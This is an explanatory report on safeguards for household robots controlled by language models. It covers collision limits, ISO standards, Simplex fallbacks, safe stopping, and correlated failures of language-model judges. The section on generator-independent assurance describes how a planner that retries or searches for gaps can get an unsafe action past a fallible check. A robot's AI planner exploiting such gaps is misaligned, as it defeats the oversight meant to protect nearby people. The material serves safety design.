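The effective mass in a collision combines the moving mass of the robot with that of the body part it hits. With an effective mass of 4 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, a collision at 0.5 m/s produces a peak force of about 158 newtons. Halving the speed halves the force, and a heavier load in the gripper increases it.

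Limiting a robot's motion, speed and force is a good way to prevent bruises and broken bones, but a hot pan can burn a child at almost any force. The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are also meant for adults at work.

### Speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring tries to stop the robot before contact. A sensor, often a laser scanner, measures the distance to the nearest person. If the distance falls below a minimum, the robot slows down or stops. ISO/TS 15066 calculates the minimum as a sum:

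S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts braking, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for a body part, such as an outstretched arm, that gets past the sensor's detection zone before the sensor responds. Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the robot doesn't measure the person's walking speed, the calculation assumes 1.6 m/s straight towards the robot.

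The robot in this example travels at 0.5 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds. All values in the example are illustrative. The last column shows what would happen if the robot waited two seconds for a language model to judge the situation before reacting.

| Term | Calculation without the language model | Without the language model | With a two-second check |
|---|---|---|---|
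| Person's movement, S_h | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.4 s) | 0.80 m | 4.00 m |
| Robot's movement before braking, S_r | 0.5 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.05 m | 1.05 m |
| Braking distance, S_s | ½ × 0.5 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Reach past the sensor, C | fixed | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Position errors, Z_d + Z_r | 0.04 m + 0.01 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| **Minimum distance, S** | | **1.10 m** | **5.30 m** |

The robot can also reduce the minimum distance by driving more slowly. If it travels at 0.3 m/s and its braking time shrinks in proportion, it needs only 0.76 m. It can then work near people at low speed instead of stopping every time someone walks past.

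With the two-second check, the robot would have to start reacting when the person was still 5.3 m away, which is longer than most kitchens. The person alone covers 3.2 m while the model produces its answer. A check this slow therefore cannot protect against collisions, however good its answers are.

Faster models would add less to the minimum distance. The small classifiers in the earlier comparison of plan checks took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task, which would add 0.25 to 1.26 m. An extra 0.25 m might be acceptable in a large room.

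A slow model can still help if the robot doesn't wait for it. Kim and colleagues suggest using more cautious motion limits until the slower check finishes. When a child enters the kitchen, for example, the robot could immediately slow down and stay farther away. If the language model then concludes that the pan is cold, the robot can return to its normal limits.

### Failure rates and performance levels

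A safety function has to act quickly and work nearly every time. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, defines performance levels for this reliability from a to e, each corresponding to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect someone, such as when a stuck relay keeps the motors running after the scanner has detected a person.

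| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a failure at the upper limit, in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | about 1 year |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | about 11 years |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | about 38 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | about 114 years |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | about 1,140 years |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, generally required level d, which is very reliable for a single robot. But if a million household robots each ran for two hours a day, level d would allow up to two dangerous failures a day in total. Most of these would hurt nobody, because a failure can only injure someone who is in the way before the fault is repaired.

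Engineers could not show by ordinary testing alone that a function reaches level d, because 95% confidence would require three million hours, or about 340 years, without a dangerous failure. They instead calculate the dangerous failure rate from the known failure rates of the components, the number of independent circuits and the share of faults that the system detects automatically. They must also follow rules for designing and testing the software.

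This approach is hard to apply to a language model. Engineers can measure how quickly relays wear out by testing many identical ones, but a model's mistakes depend on the wording of the request and on what is in the room. Engineers have no straightforward way to convert a test result such as SafeGate's into failures per hour.

### Harm without a dangerous movement

A performance level describes how reliably a safety function works, not which hazards it covers. The robot could still throw away the medicine even if its laser scanner and force limit never failed.

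It is sometimes possible to turn such a hazard into a limit on motion. Brunke and colleagues' method could in principle forbid the arm to hold medicine above a bin. For the walking frame, an engineer could define

h = 1 m − distance between the frame and its owner's chair,

so that the robot could tidy the frame without taking it out of reach. The CBF would enforce this limit as precisely as any other. But somebody, or some other software, first has to recognise that the box contains medicine or that the woman needs the frame. The limit would also have to be lifted when she has walked into the next room and wants the frame brought to her there.

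So motion limits can enforce a judgement about what matters to people, but they can't supply one.

### Which standards apply

ISO revised its standard for industrial robots in 2025. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reports that the new edition includes the safety requirements for collaborative applications, in which people and robots share a workspace. These requirements used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, as The Robot Report also notes. Part 1 of the standard is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for companies that integrate robots into workplaces.

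According to ANSI, the American standards institute, Part 1 now also has clearer requirements for functional safety, meaning the reliability of protective functions such as those above. It divides robots into two classes and specifies how to measure the maximum force of robots in Class I. It also covers cybersecurity where this affects safety, which is relevant to a robot that receives instructions over a network.

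But the new edition doesn't cover household robots. ISO (2025) states that Part 1 doesn't apply where the public, people of all ages or non-working adults have access, and gives service robots and consumer products as examples. ISO makes a similar exclusion for Part 2. A manufacturer can still use the separation formula for a robot in a kitchen, but would have to reconsider the formula's assumptions. For instance, a toddler may be too short for the scanner to detect reliably, and may run instead of walking.

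ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots, is the closer match. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that help people move and robots that carry people. Like ISO 10218, it starts from an assessment of the machine's hazards. It was written before language models controlled robots, so it was not designed for a planner that accepts almost any request.

### Robots that fall when the power is cut

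An emergency stop that cuts the power is suitable only if the robot is safe without it. This is a reasonable assumption for a robot with a wide wheeled base, but a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If it loses power, it may fall on the person who pressed the stop button, or on a child who was not in danger before.

This also changes the separation calculation. A 1.7 m tall humanoid can hit someone up to about 1.7 m away when it falls. If that distance replaces the 0.10 m braking distance in the earlier example, the minimum separation rises from 1.10 m to 2.70 m. The true minimum would be higher still, because the person may keep walking towards the robot while it falls.

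The alternative is to keep the motors running during a stop, so that the robot can stand still or lower itself to the ground. But then the stop depends on the balancing software, the joint sensors and the battery. All of these would need to be about as reliable as the simple switch they replace, which is much harder to demonstrate for software that controls dozens of joints.

Existing standards leave a gap for mobile industrial robots that have to balance actively. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance actively. ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial settings. Companies were already using actively balancing machines, according to the proposal.

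The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap for robots that have to balance actively, whether they move on legs, on wheels or by other means. It was still a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO (2025). By mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, so it still had to go through further comments and voting before publication. European standards bodies started a parallel project in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

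Even the finished standard would apply only to industrial environments. A manufacturer of humanoids for the home could borrow its requirements, but would have to work out for itself what counts as a safe stop near stairs, pets and children on the floor.

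## What the robot does after a safeguard intervenes

When a safeguard rejects an action, the robot needs a fallback, even if that is only standing still. A bad fallback can undo the benefit of a correct rejection, for example if the robot stops while holding a hot pan at the height of a child's face. Engineers therefore have to decide when the fallback takes over and make sure it is safe at that moment.

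### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it, Simplex pairs a capable but unverified controller with a backup simple enough for engineers to verify. On the household robot it would work like this:

1. The unverified part, meaning the planner and the software that turns its plans into movements, proposes the next movement.
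2. A monitor predicts where the robot would be after that movement.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the robot safe from there.
4. If it could, the robot carries out the movement. Otherwise the backup takes over.
5. The backup keeps control until the robot is well inside the safe region. Without that margin, control could flip back and forth at the boundary.

The backup doesn't have to be good at housework and may only be able to brake and hold the pan level. Engineers can hope to verify it because it does so little. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the last layer of protection for machines that use language models and similar systems.

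The check in step 3 concerns what the backup can still do, because a robot can be at a safe distance now and already be moving too fast to keep it. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people and is driving at 0.5 m/s towards a child who is standing still. As in the earlier separation example, it needs 0.5 seconds to react and brake, and travels another 0.15 m in that time. If the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, the robot also covers 0.05 m between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch at the first check that finds a distance below

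0.5 m + 0.15 m + 0.05 m = 0.70 m.

If a monitor switches to the same backup only when the robot is 0.5 m from the child, the backup brakes just as well, and the robot stops 0.35 m away from the child.

When the monitor should switch to the backup also depends on what the robot is carrying. Sudden braking could splash hot oil from a pan in the gripper, so the backup might brake over one second. The robot then travels 0.30 m before it stops, and the monitor has to switch when the child is 0.85 m away. If the child is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, that distance rises to 2.05 m. However early the backup takes over, it can't keep a moving child away from the hot pan if it can only brake, because the child can keep walking after the robot has stopped.

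### Fault injection on a delivery robot

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex system for a wheeled robot meant to deliver parcels along pavements. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its path. The backup used a simple steering rule, and the researchers tested two versions of it and a system that could switch between them.

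They then deliberately made the main controller fail. In one simulation, the fault reversed its steering. This simulation used the same simplified equations as the safety proof, and looking 0.05 seconds ahead was enough for the monitor. In 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path.

The real robot behaved differently. The table adds up the results for all three versions of the backup on three circular tracks.

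| How far ahead the monitor looked | Times the backup took over | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The monitor was fast enough, taking 0.03 milliseconds on average and about 4 at worst, while the robot chose a new movement every 50 milliseconds. The problem was that the equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay, so the proof described a robot that followed commands slightly more closely than the real one. Jäger and colleagues found the safe look-ahead by experiment, and zero violations in 70 interventions is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 4%. All three violations at 0.50 seconds happened with the system that could switch between backups.

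The researchers also let a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, steer the robot around an urban test track. With a look-ahead of 0.60 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path in three runs, and the backup took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. This is encouraging, though three runs are very few. The 1 m limit also doesn't account for a pedestrian standing on the path.

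A backup helps only with the dangers that the monitor covers. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty commands that were safe to drive but wrong, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A Simplex monitor for driving safety detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no safeguard. A monitor that also predicted mission progress raised this to 73%. Similarly, a Simplex monitor for collisions would not help with the medicine.

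### Can engineers replace the planner without a new safety argument?

Developers release new language models every few months, and repeating a full safety analysis each time would be expensive. Simplex seems to let developers change the planner without repeating the analysis, if safety depends only on the monitor and the backup.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft from September 2026, work out when this is true. They require that:

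- before each decision, the check calculates a set of permitted actions that contains no unsafe action
- the robot carries out only actions from this set and otherwise uses the fallback, and the planner has no other route to the motors
- the planner can't loosen the check, for example by reporting that it is very confident
- engineers have shown in advance that the fallback is safe whenever the robot may need it.

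Under these conditions, Wan and colleagues prove that

probability of a safety violation ≤ probability that the robot's estimate of its situation is wrong at some point + probability that the check permits an unsafe action although the estimate is right + probability that the advance argument about the fallback fails.

This sum doesn't include the planner, so the limit holds even if someone swaps the planner mid-task or the planner searches for gaps in the check. A worse planner only makes the robot use its fallback more often.

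One common way of checking plans breaks the guarantee, namely testing each proposed action separately with a test that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the child is standing where every route to the counter is unsafe, and the check wrongly accepts an unsafe route 5% of the time. A planner that proposes one route gets an unsafe one accepted with a probability of 5%. If it proposes another route after each rejection, and the check's mistakes are independent, the probability after k proposals is

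1 − 0.95ᵏ.

The risk comes to 40% after 10 proposals and 92% after 50, even if nobody attacks the robot. If a new planner makes up to ten proposals where the old one made one, the risk in this situation is eight times as high with the same check.

In practice, a check that correctly rejects one route will probably reject similar ones too, so the increase would be smaller. But several of the plan checks described earlier let the planner try again, and a language model acting as judge is sometimes wrong. One remedy is to fix the number of attempts and make the check stricter. With ten attempts and an error rate of 0.5% for each, the total in the example would be just under 5%.

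A control barrier function calculates the whole range of permitted speeds, so repeating a request does not make it more likely to get through, as long as the measured distance and the model of the robot are accurate.

Wan and colleagues also show what no check can do. Suppose a closed box holds medicine in one case and nothing in another, and the robot's sensors give the same readings for both. Then

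share of medicine boxes that the check allows into the bin + share of empty boxes that it refuses ≥ 100%.

A check that allows only 1% of the medicine boxes into the bin must therefore refuse at least 99% of the empty ones. Better sensors reduce this conflict, but a better planner doesn't. The robot can also choose an action that is acceptable whether the box is empty or contains medicine, such as putting it on a shelf.

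The draft contains proofs but no experiments, and it doesn't explain how engineers would calculate the set of safe actions. They can often do this for collisions, using distances and speeds, but nobody knows how to do it for everything a family might miss if the robot threw it away. If a manufacturer changed the planner, it could perhaps keep its argument that the robot is safe from collisions, but it would have to test again whether the robot throws away medicine or removes a walking frame that someone needs.

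### When stopping is dangerous

The last of Wan and colleagues' conditions, a fallback that is always safe, is easy to take for granted when the fallback is to stop. In fact there are different kinds of stop. The standard IEC 60204-1, as *Physical AI* (2026) summarises it, defines three categories:

| Category | What happens | What could happen to the hot pan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | The arm may sink or the gripper may let go |
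| 1 | The robot brakes, then the power goes off | The same, after the robot has stopped |
| 2 | The robot brakes and the power stays on | The robot keeps holding it, as long as the motors and software work |

Emergency stops generally have to use category 0 or 1, except where keeping the power on prevents further hazards. A brake in the arm or a gripper that stays closed without power would make both categories much safer when the robot is holding the pan. *ARC-2* (2026) points out that ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, also forbids using emergency stops as a substitute for other safeguards.

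A humanoid falls over without power, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines its safe state as standing still and balanced. The robot can also fail to reach that state safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) recorded a humanoid taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it away and putting it down. They then replayed moments from these recordings in a simulator and triggered a stop at each one. The stop controller was meant to move the robot into an upright pose with its arms in a standard position. In about 35% of these stops, the robot fell or hit something. Usually its legs stayed in place and its upper body hit something, because the stop controller had no information about the surroundings. Most of the dangerous moments came while the robot was picking up the object or putting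 it down, which household robots also do for much of the day.

Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a stop would succeed, so that the robot could stop while it still had time. At one setting in simulation, the network detected 99% of the dangerous moments but raised false alarms at 38% of the safe ones. A more balanced setting classified about 94% of each correctly. On recordings from the real robot, it detected 94% of the dangerous moments, with false alarms at 30% of the safe ones. A robot that stopped at every alarm would rarely finish a task.

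A robot's speed also affects how reliably it can stop. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stop controller for the same model of humanoid and started it from 179,650 simulated poses and speeds taken from recordings of human movement. The controller succeeded 96.4% of the time but became less reliable at around 2 to 3 m/s. In a further simulation, the researchers triggered stops at the riskiest moments of 59 movements, including running and dancing. Stops failed in 9 of 510 trials with the easier movements and in 45 of 50 with the hardest.

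Their system therefore attempts a stop only if two separate predictions have both been favourable for the last few readings. Otherwise the robot lets itself fall while its joints resist the movement, which softens the impact. This is better than a failed attempt to stay upright. But the robot stops or falls without regard to where people are, so it could still fall on a child.

### Putting down the hot pan

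Stopping can be the wrong choice even for a wheeled robot that can't fall over. In the hot-pan case described earlier, a fixed rule freezes the robot when the child walks in, leaving the pan in its gripper.

Suppose a robot carrying a hot pan freezes 1.2 m from a child because a rule prevents it from moving closer. The pan will stay hot for several minutes, and the child can still reach it in a second or two.

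Kim and colleagues would instead widen the clearance from 0.3 m to 1.0 m and have the robot put the pan down farther along the counter. The following comparison of the options uses invented figures for the rest of the scene.

| Response | Closest the robot comes to the child | Time until it has put the pan down |
|---|---|---|
| Original route, 2 m at 0.5 m/s | 0.6 m | 4 s |
| Freeze | 1.2 m, until the child moves | Until someone intervenes |
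| New route, 2.5 m at 0.25 m/s | 1.0 m | 10 s |

The original route would satisfy an ordinary collision limit but comes too close for a hot pan. The new route takes longer, but the pan is at the back of the counter after ten seconds.

This works only if the robot can keep its distance. If the child walks towards it at 0.5 m/s and the robot can move away at only 0.25 m/s, a gap of 1.5 m shrinks to 1.0 m in two seconds. Kim and colleagues would then have the robot reject the plan or ask a person. Asking takes time, so it seems better for the robot to put the pan on the nearest surface out of the child's reach, if there is one, and then call an adult.

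*ARC-2* recommends a similar order. The robot first continues its current action until it reaches a safe intermediate state, such as setting down a load at the nearest safe point. It then requests a human operator and makes a controlled stop if nobody takes over in time. If the robot breaches a hard safety limit, it may have to cut the power immediately, whatever it is doing. That last rule is hard to accept for a robot holding a hot pan without knowing whether the gripper stays closed when the power is cut.

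### Retreating, replanning and asking people

The robot has other options besides stopping. They differ greatly in how long they take.

| Fallback | Approximate delay | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.5 s in the example above | The robot falls, drops something or blocks the way |
| Retreat | The time to stop, plus the time to back away | Someone is behind the robot, or there is a wall |
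| Make a new plan | From under a second to more than 20 s | The new plan is also unsafe, or the check wrongly accepts it |
| Ask the user | From seconds to never | Nobody answers, or the wrong person says yes |
| Call a remote operator | 3 to 10 s if one is ready | The operator lacks information, or the connection fails |

The delay for a new plan depends mostly on the checks it has to pass, some of which took many seconds in the comparison described earlier. Leaving the correction to another language model can also cause new failures. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a language model supervised a robot-control model from Xiaomi and could take over when the control model seemed to be failing. With the supervisor, the robot completed 35 of the 79 tasks that it had failed for an identifiable reason when working alone. But it also failed 11 tasks that it had completed alone, and the supervisor had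 intervened in all 11. In three cases the supervisor tried to correct a grasp, missed, and left the gripper closed, so the robot couldn't try again. The experiment measured task completion and did not measure safety.

A remote operator can understand a confusing scene much better than a simple backup controller, but needs time to take control. For a robot that tightens bolts, *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) measured 3 to 10 seconds between the robot stopping and the operator effectively controlling it by hand, with an operator who was ready and knew the task. The operator succeeded in 19 of the 20 trials. In the other trial, the robot collided with itself and the operator didn't notice. A household robot driving at 0.5 m/s would cover 1.5 to 5 m in 3 to 10 seconds, so it has to be in a safe state before it calls the operator.

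Network delay adds to this. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a mobile robot with delays of up to half a second, and found that people begin to notice a delay at 100 to 200 milliseconds. With a delay of half a second, the household robot moves 0.25 m before a stop command reaches it.

People also differ in when they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and help it when it had difficulty. Novices intervened significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot more time to free itself. Most owners of household robots would be novices, so they may well interrupt a robot that is about to solve the problem itself.

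These participants had nothing else to do and had been told to expect trouble. A parent who is cooking, and whose robot has worked without incident for months, will probably react later or not at all. The experiment didn't measure this, but Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which switching between tasks made operators slower and more prone to error.

A robot that asks a person for help should therefore be able to wait safely, and should treat silence as a refusal. This works well for the medicine, since the box can stay on the counter overnight without hurting anyone. It also works for the walking frame if the robot leaves the frame next to its owner while waiting for her answer. The robot has to put the hot pan down before it asks.

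### When the robot stops too often

Every fallback interrupts the robot's work. In the safety design for industrial humanoids mentioned above, the robot stays stopped until an operator has cleared the cause and confirmed the restart, so that it doesn't suddenly move while someone is still next to it. In a factory an operator is usually close by, but at home an owner who depends on the robot to bring her walking frame may be unable to get to the robot to restart it. If a false alarm stops it in the hall, she has to wait for a visitor or try to walk without the frame.

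Research from April 2026 found that false safety signals can halt robots controlled by language models. Such a halt can itself endanger someone who relies on the robot. Designers can let the robot restart by itself after minor interruptions, such as a person walking past, and require a manual reset only after serious ones. They then have to show that the robot can reliably distinguish minor interruptions from serious ones.

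## How safeguards combine to change the risk of the whole system

A second safeguard adds protection only if it covers the hazard and doesn't fail at the same moments as the first. Safeguards also create some risk. The table lists the four example hazards against the main kinds of safeguard.

| Hazard | Plan check | Motion limit | Fallback | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drives into a person | Little help, since the person may appear after the check | Yes, if a sensor detects the person | Stopping works if the robot stays upright | Too slow |
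| Hot pan near a child | Yes, if the child is already in the kitchen | Yes, if something has marked the pan as hot | The robot has to put the pan down out of reach | Too slow once the robot is moving |
| Medicine thrown away | Yes, if the world model records what is in the box | Only with a special limit for medicine and bins | Leaving the box where it is | Yes, if the person knows what is in the box |
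| Walking frame taken away | Only with information about who needs the frame | Only with a special limit around the owner's chair | Leaving the frame beside its owner | Yes, if the robot asks the owner |

The hot pan is the only case with two automatic safeguards that could each prevent the harm without special preparation. When a person is in the robot's path, preventing harm depends almost entirely on the motion limit, and a better plan check would hardly help.

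### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose the planner proposes ten dangerous actions per 1,000 hours of use, such as carrying the hot pan past the child. The plan check misses 5% of them and the motion limit misses 10%. If the misses are independent, the robot carries out

10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.05 dangerous actions per 1,000 hours.

Now suppose the motion limit uses the same world model as the plan check, and a fifth of the plan check's misses happen because the child is missing from that model. Of the 0.5 dangerous actions the plan check lets through, the motion limit can't stop the 0.1 that result from the child being missing. It misses 10% of the other 0.4, which adds 0.04. The total is 0.14, nearly three times the first estimate.

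In those 1,000 hours, the safeguards also stop the robot 100 times when nothing is wrong. If one in 1,000 of these false stops hurts someone, they add 0.1 injuries.

| System | Dangerous actions carried out | Harmful false stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both safeguards, independent misses | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Both safeguards, a fifth of the plan check's misses shared | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
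| As above, with a stricter plan check | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

In the last row, the stricter plan check misses only 2.5% of dangerous actions, but it raises the number of false stops to 300 and makes the robot more dangerous overall.

The totals count every dangerous action as an injury, which is too pessimistic. If only half of these actions hurt someone, the third row gives 0.07 injuries from missed actions and 0.1 from false stops, so the safeguards cause more injuries than they fail to prevent. They are still well worth having, because the robot would cause five injuries without them. A full estimate would also weight each injury by its severity, since a burnt child is usually worse than a bruised shin.

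The multiplication works only for hazards that both safeguards cover. If all ten dangerous actions were attempts to throw away medicine, an ordinary motion limit would stop none of them, and the robot would carry out an average of 0.5 instead of 0.05.

### When one fault disables several safeguards

Engineers call the missing child a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that disables several safeguards at once. A standard way to describe it is the beta factor, β, which is the probability that a failure of one safeguard comes from a cause that also disables the other. In the example β is 0.2, and the general formula is

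dangerous actions carried out = dangerous proposals × plan check's miss rate × [β + (1 − β) × motion limit's miss rate].

With β = 0.2, there would still be 0.1 dangerous actions per 1,000 hours even if the motion limit never failed for any other reason. Giving the motion limit its own way of detecting the child could remove up to 0.09 of the 0.14 dangerous actions per 1,000 hours, while halving its ordinary miss rate would remove only 0.02.

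A shared sensor is the simplest reason several safeguards might fail at once. If steam from a pan blocks the robot's only camera, the world model, the plan check and the motion limit may all fail to account for a nearby child. A laser scanner connected to a separate safety controller doesn't use the camera, although it may have blind spots of its own.

Safeguards with different sensors can still share a world model. In one of RoboGuard's tests on a real robot, someone told the robot to find a person and drive into them. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* reports that RoboGuard wrote no constraint at first, because the world model was empty. RoboGuard let the robot explore and wrote the constraint only once the mapping software had recorded a person. This worked because the software found the person in time. Otherwise, neither RoboGuard nor a motion limit using the same map would have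 protected them.

Shared written rules can also cause several safeguards to fail together. The same paper reports tests of RoboGuard with three general rules: respect people's privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. None mentions taking away something a person needs. If a manufacturer copied these rules into the planner's prompt, the plan check and the instructions for remote operators, the planner, the check and the operators could all allow the robot to remove the walking frame.

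Training data is hard to inspect. If two language models learned from similar texts, both may treat a cardboard box as rubbish, and rewording the second model's prompt might not prevent this.

It is useful for a safeguard to share some information with the system it backs up, because a safeguard with very little information has to be cautious. *Synergistic Simplex* describes a self-driving car in which a simple, verified obstacle detector backs up a neural network. Certification standards normally forbid such a backup from using the output of unverified software, because an error in that software could spread to the backup. The paper lets the backup use lane markings detected by a neural network. It argues that the lane detector and the main obstacle detector don't depend on each other's output, so an error in one doesn't cause an error in the other.

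By the same reasoning, a household robot's motion limit could perhaps use the planner's map of the furniture but not its list of people. But two programs can be independent in this sense and still use the same camera. The paper's backup avoids sharing a camera by detecting obstacles with a laser.

### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason popularized the Swiss cheese model of accidents. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Google DeepMind uses this image to describe the safeguards on its robots.

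The Swiss cheese model gives a good reason to use several imperfect safeguards, but it can also mislead. A common cause can defeat every safeguard at once, whereas the model treats their gaps as randomly scattered, in which case a few more safeguards would cover nearly everything. Safeguards also differ in what they cover, though the model shows them as equal slices. An ordinary motion limit, for example, does nothing to prevent medicine errors. The model also leaves out the harm that safeguards themselves can cause, such as when a robot stops in a dark hallway and someone trips over it.

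### Do language models miss the same dangers?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks miss the same dangerous actions. The tests involved software agents, which can, for example, delete a company's database. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. All of them examined 560 actions that they should have blocked.

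| Checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second language model missed 29 of the 59 actions that the first one missed, while the fixed rules missed only 7 of them. So the second language model was much less useful than its own accuracy suggested.

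Yang turns such results into an equivalent number of independent checks:

equivalent number = ln(share missed by all) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the individual miss rates).

For the two language models in the table, this gives ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3. When Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, a pair of language models was equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks, and the fixed rules combined with one language model were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Using models from different companies hardly helped.

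These miss rates depend heavily on how referrals to a human are counted. One judge asked for human review of 47 of the 560 actions, and its miss rate was 1.4% if these counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. A household robot that asks its owner about everything suspicious could get a similarly low miss rate, but the family is safe only if someone answers and the answer is correct.

Combining different kinds of check also doesn't help if one of them performs badly. The fixed rules missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud computing, which they were not designed for. Adding rules for that area reduced their overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses, but the new rules caught only easy cases that a group of three language models had already caught.

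Yang found no significant link between misses by the fixed rules and misses by the language models, but there was too little data to show that the misses were independent. On another team's set of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the fixed rules' misses overlapped more with those of the language models. The tests did not include attacks adapted to get past the checks.

Yang's checks all received the same accurate text of the action. On a robot, that text may be wrong. If it describes the medicine as a "cardboard box", a fixed rule and a language model that both receive it will both fail, even though they work differently.

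Language models also share mistakes on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so a better model won't necessarily be a better independent check.

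Adding more language-model judges quickly stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)* found that nine models from seven families gave about as much information as two to two and a half independent votes, and that adding judges beyond five made almost no difference. *Agreement Overstates Evidence (2026)* reports that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company, although mixing leading commercial models with openly available ones gave the most independent information.

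But the overlap between two models' errors varies a lot. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models (2026)*, which tested four pairs of models, the two models in a pair gave the same wrong answer in 2.1% to 46.5% of the comparisons where at least one was wrong. A manufacturer would therefore have to test its own planner and judge together on household hazards. These studies mostly used exam questions and comparisons of written answers, so their figures can't be used directly in a robot's risk estimate.

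### Kim and colleagues' architecture

Kim and colleagues propose a design for robots that tries to limit shared failures. It has three main requirements:

- The safeguards are independent of the model they guard, as described earlier.
- Each safeguard is a specialised module for one kind of failure, which engineers can test and replace separately.
- No command can reach the motors without passing through the safeguards.

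The design separates detecting a danger from responding to it. A monitoring layer examines the robot's perception, plans and movements, and may use extra sensors to check the main sensors' readings. It passes warnings to the decision gate and the action gate, Kim and colleagues' versions of a plan check and a motion limit.

To reduce shared errors, the monitoring layer uses explicit information, such as the list of planned actions or the arm's path. It doesn't use the planner's internal numerical representations unless the planner outputs them, because a misunderstanding inside the planner could carry over into the check.

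Kim and colleagues also want the two gates to work together, since the robot could become useless if each were as strict as possible. Suppose each gate wrongly stops 7% of harmless tasks, independently of the other. Together they stop

1 − 0.93² = 13.5%.

The proposed remedy is for the decision gate to approve a risky plan if the action gate can control the danger, for instance by keeping a wider clearance around the child in the hot-pan example.

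This would reduce false stops, but it would also give up some of the protection of having two safeguards. When the decision gate approves a plan because the action gate can handle it, only the action gate protects the child. And if both gates rely on the monitoring layer to detect the child, both fail when it misses the child. A simple laser scanner that can stop the robot without the monitoring layer would be a sensible addition.

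Kim and colleagues admit that independence is the hardest requirement to meet when the safeguard is itself a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as GPT or Gemini). They call for ways to measure how much the failures of such models overlap. Yang's method might do this, but nobody has yet shown that it works for robots. Kim and colleagues' paper argues for an architecture and contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how much safer these gates would make a robot.

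### Three layers and the probability that all of them hold

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to calculate the safety of a whole system from its layers. In their example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting.

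The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes its surroundings, and would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours. The operational layer checks the current situation, and blocks the visit to room 15 because a medical procedure is under way there. The functional layer controls the robot's movement, for instance halting it when a resident steps into the corridor.

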